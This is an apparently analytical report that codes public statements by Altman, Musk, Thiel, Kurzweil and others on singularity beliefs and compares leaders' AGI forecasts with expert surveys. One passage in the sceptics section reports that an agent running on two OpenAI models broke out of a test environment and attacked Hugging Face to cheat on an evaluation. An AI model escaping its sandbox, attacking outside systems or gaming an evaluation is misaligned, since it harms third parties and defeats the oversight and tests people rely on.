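Altman's essay contains only the first step. The Truthdig article infers the second by reasoning that humans and a superintelligence can form "one team" only if they become one species, and that a superintelligence can't become biological. But Altman described a team whose members all care about each other's well-being, and people can be on a team with others quite unlike them. He also gave friendship with a chatbot as one form of merging. Truthdig quoted that line fairly but dismissed it because friendship doesn't sound like a true merge. That is a reasonable objection to Altman's use of the word, though it doesn't show that he secretly meant uploading.

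Truthdig quoted a 2016 New Yorker interview in which Sam Altman described uploading brains into the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version of the merge" and added, "I'd love that." Truthdig also reported that he later signed up with Nectome, a startup that proposed to preserve his brain so it could be digitized after his death. This is good evidence that Altman likes the idea of uploading himself, but weak evidence that he wants everyone else to do it. By calling uploading the crazy version, he also implied that there are tamer ones.

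The third step is a dispute about what makes someone human. Torres (2025), a critic of the AI industry, argued in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that nobody can upload a self. Software can be copied, so if an upload of you were really you, two uploads would both be you, and when one of them died you would be alive and dead at once. Kurzweil, an enthusiast, describes merging as people expanding who they are. Since a critic may call the same future extinction that an enthusiast calls growth, a coder shouldn't attribute the critic's description to the enthusiast, however good the critic's argument is. The copying argument also doesn't apply to electrodes or chatbots.

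Truthdig also claimed that, according to Altman, the superintelligence and the people who have merged with it will enslave those who refuse. The quotation behind this claim describes a world without a merge, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". Altman did not mention people who refuse to merge when others do there. He discussed them later in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he expected many people to live much as before while some decided to "plug in".

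Altman accepted that merging would be good, at least compared with the alternatives he could see. But he presented the disappearance of humanity as the outcome to avoid, which is the opposite of the view in the subtitle.

He may also have changed his mind since 2017. The Nation (2026) quoted him as writing that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them", and contrasted this with the older essay. The two statements are fairly consistent, since he already saw replacement as the bad outcome in 2017 and "augment" is close to what he meant by merging. He was also still interested enough in brain–computer links to co-found a company that develops them, "in a personal capacity" according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*. His code for merging can stay, but it needs the 2017 date beside it.

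### Musk's bootloader remarks

Musk used the bootloader comparison before Altman did, and he has returned to it for twelve years. In a post on 3 August 2014, quoted in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that we are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that, unfortunately, it was increasingly probable that we are. On 2 April 2025 he dropped the words "hope" and "unfortunately" and wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

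The 2014 post is a clear rejection of the desirability claim, at least where succession is concerned. The 2025 post leaves out two words from the earlier one and contains a prediction but no judgement of it. Arena's essayist heard despair in it, and also something like wonder, but both are guesses about how the man who posted it felt.

On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading super intelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Within days, several well-known people had read this as a wish to replace humanity. Torres collected their reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller, another psychologist, thought that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk had claimed that we are building a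 "successor species", a phrase that does not appear in the post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more restrained, reporting that Musk had recast his old warning while still voicing concern about AI safety.

The critics have a fair case, because "great" is a word of approval and Musk had compared humanity to a bootloader the year before. However, a bootloader stops running once the operating system has started, but it isn't necessarily deleted, so the comparison suggests that humans lose control and leaves open whether they die out. Musk may also have been describing what success means for a bootloader without being glad to be one.

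The context makes the post even harder to interpret. Musk had spent the previous day promoting the term "SI", and he was replying to a fan who had written that "Elon was calling it SI in 2014". They were bantering about a word, and the bootloader line was an obvious reference to the 2014 post. Two weeks later he was joking in the same style. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) quoted his prediction that super persuasive super intelligences would "one-shot" many people, possibly including himself. The term is gaming slang for beating an opponent with a single attack. He may have meant the prediction as a warning, a joke or both.

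The October post therefore fails the retraction test, because Musk could deny that he wants machines to succeed humanity without retracting anything in the post. He gets "no clear statement" on desirability. A coder who took the post at face value would record "accepts", and one who relied on the 2014 post would record "rejects", so his category depends on the coder's rules about dates and jokes.

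Other remarks from that autumn are even less useful as evidence. During a debate over whether users should be allowed to abuse chatbots, Musk wrote that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain "is not ok". Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, took him to be siding with those who think machines have feelings. Even if he was, wanting to protect machines from cruelty doesn't imply wanting them to take over from humans.

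In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. He compared people to chimpanzees and said it was hard to imagine the chimpanzee being in charge. He also put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and said he swings between exhilaration and terror, sometimes within a day. This ambivalence suggests that he has not calmly decided that machines should take over, although he also argued that nobody can realistically stop AI and that it is better to keep building it.

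Musk's most quoted remark on the singularity doesn't show whether he expects AI to improve itself. In July 2026 he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. An essay in Arena explains his warnings about the singularity as warnings about self-improving AI, but that definition is the essayist's. The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) attributed a different idea to him, that the true singularity comes when AI makes inroads in the physical world. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joked that we would be in the singularity once we had a terawatt of data centres, Musk asked how far into it. He expected people to find themselves in the singularity and think "we've still got a long way to go" (transcript in Patel, *Elon Musk*). Musk has used the word for a long period with no obvious start, and none of these remarks commits him to the view that AI systems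 will design their successors. This report therefore classes his position on self-improvement as "no clear statement", though a longer search of his posts could easily turn up one.

The News International article also quotes Musk as saying that humans are just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, without the qualifier "increasingly appears" that he used the year before. The article gives no date or link for the quotation, so under the fourth step of the procedure, a coder would have to find the original before using it.

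Public statements may also be insincere. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi (2026) called Musk an unreliable narrator who often makes false statements on purpose and whose timelines mean nothing. The blogger also concluded that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That conclusion is a paraphrase, and it depends on taking seriously a speaker whom the blogger had just advised readers to distrust. Coding Musk's statements can't show whether he is sincere, so "accepts" means only that he has publicly committed himself to the claim.

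### Counting the six

The table has codes only for Altman and Musk. "Not searched" means that nobody has gone through that person's statements for this count, so he may well have made a clear statement.

| Chief executive | Timing claim | Self-improvement claim | Desirability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
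| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Accepts (2025) | Accepts, narrowly (2025) | Accepts for merging (2017) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Accepts (July 2026) | No clear statement | No clear statement |

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) includes quotations from Amodei and Altman under a headline about views on the singularity, but neither quotation is relevant to any of the three claims. Amodei compared the document that Anthropic uses to shape the character of its AI model, Claude, to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens on reaching adulthood. Altman discussed whose values AI should follow.

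Four people are missing from the table, but it can still give a range, using the same worst-case reasoning as for people who don't answer a survey. The low end counts none of the four as accepting the claim, and the high end counts all of them. Leaving out a person who has made no clear statement shrinks the total and shifts the range upwards.

| Claim | Altman and Musk, unclear counted as disbelief | Altman and Musk, unclear left out | All six, unclear counted as disbelief | All six, unclear left out |
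|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 33–100% | 33–100% |
| Self-improvement | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 17–83% | 20–100% |
| Desirability | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 17–83% | 20–100% |

At least two of the six chief executives therefore accept the timing claim, and at least one accepts both claims that make up singularity belief. Beyond these minimums, the ranges are too wide to be of much use, and narrowing them would require searching the other four executives' records.

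Even a complete search wouldn't settle how to count people who have said nothing about the self-improvement claim. Suppose it showed that two of the four accept the claim and the other two have never mentioned it. Three of the six would then be believers if silence counts as disbelief, or three out of three if silent people are left out. Both figures would be equally correct summaries of the same table, so anyone who reports one should report the other.

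Counting silent people as nonbelievers gives a minimum, because some of them will be believers. Leaving them out assumes that they think like those who speak, which is doubtful. A chief executive who expects the singularity soon may talk about it often, while one who finds it silly has little reason to bring it up. But some believers may keep quiet because the subject alarms people. The technologist Jaron Lanier told Vox that he has met many AI workers who would welcome a future without humans, as Torres reported in 2025. Lanier gave no names or number, so researchers can't code these people as believers. The same problem applies to the remark in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that "plenty of people" in Silicon Valley celebrate the merging of humans and machines.

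These reports are a reason to suspect that public statements understate support for the desirability claim, but they don't justify treating silence as hidden belief. Truthdig came close to doing so when it called Altman a supporter of human extinction who is "generally careful not to publicly advertise this". If a statement is taken as evidence that he holds the view and silence as evidence that he is being careful, nothing he says or leaves unsaid could count against it.

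### Adding Kurzweil, Thiel and Page

Articles about singularity belief often feature Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel, and Larry Page, the Google co-founder who clashed with Musk over AI. Adding them to the list would break the first rule of the procedure, because they would be chosen for their supposed views.

Kurzweil accepts the timing claim, with his long-standing dates of 2029 and 2045, and the desirability claim. In November 2026, Fortune quoted him on whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He said that the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers, and that putting language and purpose into machines is "a way of us expanding who we are". He has some stake in the answer, since he advises a company that makes brain–computer interfaces. His position on self-improvement remains hard to place. Adding him to the list raises the minimum share who accept the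 desirability claim from one in six (17%) to two in seven (29%), although none of the original six has changed his mind.

If, hypothetically, two of the six chief executives were believers, the share would be 33%. Adding three people because they are famous believers would raise it to five out of nine, or 56%.

Thiel's statements are much less clear than his reputation. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat told him that some people in AI hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said the question had many others implicit in it. When Douthat asked simply whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes.

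Coverage focused on Thiel's hesitation, as in Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*. The headline is accurate but omits his answer. He said "yes" and, as Torres reported in 2025, immediately added that he wanted technology to transform people far more radically than it does now, so that they could change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Recording only the "yes" would therefore also misrepresent his view. He may have hesitated because he wants humanity to survive but not in its present form. Later in the interview he rejected uploading for himself, saying "I'd rather have my body" and that he didn't want to be just a program that simulates him.

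This is fairly conventional transhumanism. Torres went further, writing that transhumanists like Thiel apparently want to create a new species that will take over and rule the world. Nothing in the quoted exchange is about ruling anyone, and Torres acknowledged that Thiel doesn't seem to endorse replacing people with AI.

Thiel gets "no clear statement" rather than "rejects" on the desirability claim, which holds that merging with machines or being succeeded by them would be good. A person accepts the claim by liking either outcome but rejects it only by disliking both. Thiel ruled out uploading for himself and wanted humanity to survive, but he did not rule out brain implants. Altman gets "accepts" because he likes one of the two outcomes. This asymmetry raises the count of believers, so a proper study should code merging and succession separately.

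Thiel is more doubtful about timing than his reputation suggests. He told Douthat that AI was better than the alternative of "nothing at all", and that without it we would be in almost total stagnation. The forum post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* describes him as a leading proponent of the idea that technological progress has slowed down, and as an early funder of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. A coder might class him as a believer based on his donations or a sceptic based on his speeches about stagnation. He doesn't say in any of these remarks when, if ever, AI will overtake people, so he gets "no clear statement" on timing as well as on self-improvement. Adding him lowers the minimum share for the desirability claim from two in seven to two in eight.

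Page would need the same search as the four missing chief executives. Other people's accounts of what he believes, including accounts of his quarrel with Musk, would not replace that search because they would be paraphrases, the least reliable evidence here.

### The sceptics

A code of "rejects" needs as clear a statement as a code of "accepts", and many well-known expressions of doubt are about other questions. In the Fortune collection, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues most firmly against treating AI as a new kind of being. He insists that AI systems are not conscious and do not feel or suffer, and that they must remain that way if humanity is to flourish. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, doesn't believe that large language models are conscious either, according to Novak. Neither remark is a rejection of the timing claim or the self-improvement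 claim, because a machine with no inner life could still outthink everyone and design a better machine. Suleyman's view does count against some of the reasons people give for welcoming AI successors, because a galaxy full of machines is much less attractive if they feel nothing.

In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping human control would be only one part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models had been trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

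If Jackson's definition is right, he has a good answer to Altman and Musk's claim that the singularity has already arrived. But his argument doesn't answer the timing claim well, because an AI system could exceed human intelligence and still be obedient. Jackson also didn't rule out his conditions being met in a few years. He would count as rejecting "we are in the singularity now" and as unclear on everything else.

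Some of the clearest rejections on record come from the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* remarks. T. J. Rodgers thought that if the singularity were there, people would have seen it by then, but the developments of the past few years weaken that kind of argument. Jeff Hawkins argued that runaway growth uses up resources exponentially, which is a claim about any period. Even so, a researcher who wants to know what Hawkins believes in 2026 needs a statement from around that year. Musk's wording shifted from "unfortunately" to "great" in twelve years, which is reason enough not to assume that old codes still apply.

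Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is probably the sceptic whom believers argue with most. He is known for doubting that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. That doubt is about one method, so it doesn't show that he rejects the singularity. Someone could think language models are a dead end and still expect a different kind of AI to overtake people within fifteen years, which might be soon enough to satisfy the timing claim. Someone could also expect language models to reach human level and then stop improving. To classify LeCun fairly, a researcher would need dated statements in which he addresses when machines will surpass people by any method, and whether they would then improve themselves in a runaway process.

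Marcus, another sceptic, thought in 2017 that machines might need decades to read and reason as fluently as people, yet he called Musk's October 2026 post terrifying. The two views are compatible, because a person can doubt that a superintelligence is close and still be alarmed that a very rich man seems to want one to take over.

Collections of quotations also tend to leave out people who doubt that any of this will happen. The six contributors to the Fortune collection, part of a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", discuss whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge with it and whether it can be conscious. Fortune didn't include the question of whether AI will exceed human intelligence, so a reader counting the answers would find no one who denied it.

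## How belief relates to forecasts of when AI will match humans

Belief in the singularity includes the timing claim, so believers expect human-level AI soon by definition. It is less clear why the best-known leaders give earlier dates than most researchers and forecasters, or whose dates better fit AI progress so far.

### The forecasts side by side

Technology leaders mostly give their forecasts in interviews and at conferences. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected several from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, quoted a more guarded remark by Altman to the German newspaper Die Welt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his forecast to the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025.

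The other forecasts come from groups. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reported the latest results. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and published their forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. Before an invitation-only summit in 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey and agreed to share their answers.

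| Forecaster | What is forecast | Date | Forecast made | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 | One person |
| Altman, OpenAI | AGI, with no definition | Probably before January 2029 | Early 2025 | One person |
| Altman, OpenAI | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | September 2025 | One person |
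| Musk, xAI | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Late 2024 | One person |
| Musk, xAI | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | By 2030, later about 2031 | Late 2024, then July 2026 | One person |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain | 50% by 2030 | July 2025 | One person |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all |
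| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 | Same survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Expert panel and superforecasters |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", which must pass a short list of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters |
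| Metaculus | "First general AI system", which must pass a harder list that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| AI safety leaders | AI able to fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 50% by 2033 | February 2026 | 59 people |

Altman's 2030 remark can't be compared with anything else in the table, because a model might do things people cannot and still be far from human level. Calculators, for example, already do sums that no person could. His AGI forecast doesn't define AGI, so it can't be compared either. Musk's two forecasts require a common scale for human and machine intelligence, which nobody has. The Metaculus dates depend on particular tests, which a system could pass without being able to do most jobs.

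The Forecasting Research Institute's middle year for AGI, 2050, assumes that most of its expert panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The experts therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40% (half of 80%), and their date for even odds is some years later.

The fairest comparison is between Hassabis and this panel, because both were talking about mental work and both set a high standard. Hassabis gave a 50% chance by 2030, while the panel put the 50% point after 2050. Comparing the safety leaders with AI Impacts' researchers is also fairly reasonable, because both surveys asked when machines could do jobs better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone would use them. The safety leaders' date was 2033 and the researchers' was 2098. But the safety leaders' date was for only nine in ten roles, and the last tenth could take a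 long time.

### How the wording moves the date

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind at the time according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The forecast dates for these two milestones are 56 years apart, and the gap was even larger in AI Impacts' previous survey.

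The researchers who were asked about tasks gave AI a 10% chance of matching humans by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked about occupations gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

A job consists of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task must also outdo them at every job. The date forecast for jobs should be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later, which means at least one group can't have meant its answer literally.

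thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quoted the organisers as saying that they did not know what caused the gap, and that if the two phrases refer to the same event, it would seem to be a framing effect. He wondered whether people expected humans to keep AI out of at least one job. That would explain the gap if the survey had asked what will happen in the labour market, but the questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps "every task" makes a researcher think of tests for AI models, while "every occupation" makes her think of a midwife or a plumber.

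By the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts didn't publish until September 2026, the tasks date had moved up to 2042. Portfolio gave the earlier dates as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. An older survey makes the trend look less steady. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reported that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 put even odds at around 2040 to 2050, close to what researchers said twelve years later. The samples and definitions differed, so this doesn't show that researchers' forecasts moved later and then earlier again, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the trend from 2061 to 2042.

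The median forecast also depends on calculations that readers rarely see. In AI Impacts' surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst must then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one, and that both steps need judgement. Suppose three people's curves give probabilities of 90%, 30% and 20% that AI will match humans by 2042. Averaging these gives 47%, which is close to even odds, while taking their median gives only 30%.

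For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. With so few replies, the worst-case method used earlier for Huang's poll gives a range so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The organisers also thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew its names from. If those researchers expect AI sooner, 2042 is later than the field as a whole expects.

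### Leaders' forecasts that have fallen due

Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 is the easiest to judge. Such an AI should be able to do the most important parts of AI research without help. In November 2026, nearly a year after his deadline, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) reported on AI research inside Anthropic. It concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some people were therefore still better than the best AI at work that takes intelligence, so Musk was wrong unless intelligence is defined much more narrowly, such as by a score on a written test.

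He has moved his other forecast from 2030 to about 2031. This is a small change for this field, but he had been "100%" sure of the earlier date.

Amodei's forecast is much harder to judge, because it depends on what he meant by "almost all things". If he included cooking, nursing and laying bricks, the forecast is far from coming true, but if he meant only work done on a computer, someone could reasonably defend it. METR's finding doesn't refute it, because METR compared AI with some of the best AI researchers in the world, while Amodei compared it with almost all humans, almost none of whom can make important contributions to training a frontier model.

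That defender would start with mathematics. In *AI #196*, thezvi reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof was first 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. This is a commentator's account, so it deserves some caution. The same post described AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing, which most educated adults can do tolerably well.

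Amodei's forecast covers 2026 and 2027, so only the first half of that period is ending now. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported Amodei's date only as 2027, so anyone who checks the forecast using that article won't learn that he also named 2026.

Altman has committed himself to less. He told Die Welt that models developed as soon as 2026 could be "quite surprising", a prediction that no event could contradict. In *The Gentle Singularity* he predicted, a little more specifically, that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy that prediction, even with a mathematician involved, but so would much smaller results, because he didn't say how novel an insight had to be.

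Some leaders think forecasts of AGI are out of date. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told a London conference in 2026 that AGI had probably been reached already. Newcomer's *CVAI London* quoted him as explaining that "you can point it at any problem and it can basically exceed human capabilities". Altman's forecast of AGI before January 2029 has already come true by Gomez's standard, but not by AI Impacts' standard, which covers every task.

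Researchers who are given the same definition of AGI and can use the same AI systems can still disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

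### Experts who expected slower progress

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress, and some of these errors are easier to prove because the questions were precise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035, Gizmodo reported. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

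Superforecasters have since moved their AGI forecasts earlier too. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave even odds of AGI by 2081. In the 2026 panel, that date was 2047, 34 years earlier. The two rounds may have defined AGI differently, and the 2081 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, but the shift is still large for four years.

If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, it is another case. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which a mathematical institute offered a million dollars each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. Events with a 30% chance often happen, so the proof wouldn't refute the second group, but their forecast would be less accurate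 than the first group's. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first group would score (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04 and the second (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. An uninformed forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

Some people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously have since moved their forecasts later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI automates coding in 2027. By the end of that year, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune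 sumbră*, they forecast superintelligence in 2034.

Just after the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development, METR published a report on Anthropic that found the effect to be large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of capabilities had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

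Eli Lifland, a member of the project, had a median forecast of about 2030 for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that can take over AI research. He moved it to 2027 after the report, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that trends would accelerate the way they did. METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

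Lifland's new forecast could also be wrong. The project's members moved their dates back and then forward again within about a year, so anyone quoting a date needs to say which month the forecast is from.

These failures don't show that the leaders are right about AGI. A maths contest has a mark scheme and a deadline, and AI companies can train for it. Experts who underestimated AI progress on such tests could still be right that bottlenecks will delay progress elsewhere. One member of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel wrote that the economy may have thousands of bottlenecks that people will discover only once other processes have become much faster.

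### Four reasons for the gap

Definitions explain part of the gap between leaders and other forecasters, and possibly most of it. The 2023 wording effect alone was 69 years, more than three times the distance between Hassabis and the expert panel. Some news reports also overstate the disagreement. Gizmodo wrote that the 2025 panel gave the tech leaders' timeline only a 23% chance, but the panel was voting on a scenario in which, by 2030, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, find new cures for cancer and compress years of research into days. Altman could be right about AGI before 2029 even if AI had done none of these things by then. Still, Hassabis and the 2026 panel used similar definitions and remained at least twenty years apart, so something besides definitions must also contribute to the gap.

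Leaders' forecasts may differ from outsiders' because leaders know more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside a few companies. METR's investigation is the best test of this so far. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates and interviews with researchers over about 11 weeks. The unreleased models made it hard to maintain that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, which thezvi pointed out someone could argue from public models alone. Several outsiders moved towards the leaders' dates after seeing the results, as one would expect if they had been missing information.

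This explanation has two problems. First, the acceleration METR measured began around October 2025, after every leader's forecast in the table except Musk's latest. Amodei can't have based his January 2025 forecast on it, although he may have seen other things that outsiders had not. Second, being close to the research can also mislead people. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A worker's output and a company's progress are different quantities, but an insider who judged by his own productivity could easily overestimate how fast the field was moving.

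Outsiders also can't check everything, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat quoted McCandlish as calling this a trade-off, since the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reported uncertainty and some disagreement within METR's team.

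Differences in who chooses to join AI companies could produce the same gap, even if company researchers know no more than others and working there changes nobody's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 100 expect AGI by 2030 and 900 do not. If half of the 100 join AI companies because they want to be there when it happens, and 5% of the 900 join for the salary, the companies employ 50 believers and 45 doubters. More than half of company researchers then expect AGI by 2030, compared with about 6% of those outside.

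Selection probably explains much of the early date in the survey of safety leaders. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on its dangers or be invited to a summit about them. Half of the 59 respondents gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, and the latest date anyone gave was 2045. Such close agreement might reflect good evidence, but surveying people who attended because they already expected AGI soon would also produce it.

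For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. This could be because company researchers have better information or because believers are more likely to work there, and the interviews don't show which. Testing this would require asking people for their timelines before they join a company and again a few years later. If their timelines were already short before they joined, selection would be the better explanation, but if they shortened afterwards, the cause could be either information or pressure from colleagues.

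Leaders may also have reason to announce early dates regardless of what they privately expect, since an exciting forecast is good marketing. There is little evidence on this point. If attendees at the Cerebral Valley conference did most often name 2030 in their anonymous survey, at least some people in the industry give early dates even when they can't get credit for them. The press also tends to report company targets as predictions. Altman called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an internal goal, and HotNews.ro noted his warning that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it.

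Incentives can sustain the gap even when leaders are honest and well informed. thezvi complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and asked why people needed METR to confirm it before they changed their forecasts. One answer is that investors and rivals also heard those statements, so the companies could benefit from making them. People who know that a company benefits from a claim have reason to discount it, even when it is true.

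### Do forecasters expect AI in time for themselves?

Some people suspect a more personal motive. Believers who hope, as Ray Kurzweil does, that AI could cure ageing have a strong reason to think it will arrive before they die. This suspicion is called the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of 257 predictions about AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala compared each date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If the law were true, the two should usually be close together. Only 12 of the 95 predicted dates (13%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

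More than a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would match humans 15 to 25 years from when they spoke, and experts did so about as often as non-experts. Twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that they will rarely have to answer for the prediction.

The test counts strongly against the law as stated, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking in general. If a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 predicts AI in 20 years, her prediction counts against the law because the date falls 20 years before her expected death. She would still live to see it, though, and she may have picked the date for that reason.

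The leaders in the table don't fit the law either. They are in their forties and fifties and expect human-level AI within a few years, so their predicted dates fall decades before they can expect to die. Kurzweil doesn't fit it well because he will turn 97 in 2045, though he has long argued that medicine will keep people alive until then.

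## How belief shaped AI companies, investment and hiring

Technologists who expect AI to surpass human intelligence soon have made AGI a company's goal, sought investors who expect the same, funded research that earns no money, and hired people who want to take part in building it. It is harder to show that the belief caused these choices, because people also start companies to get rich, to beat a rival or because the science interests them.

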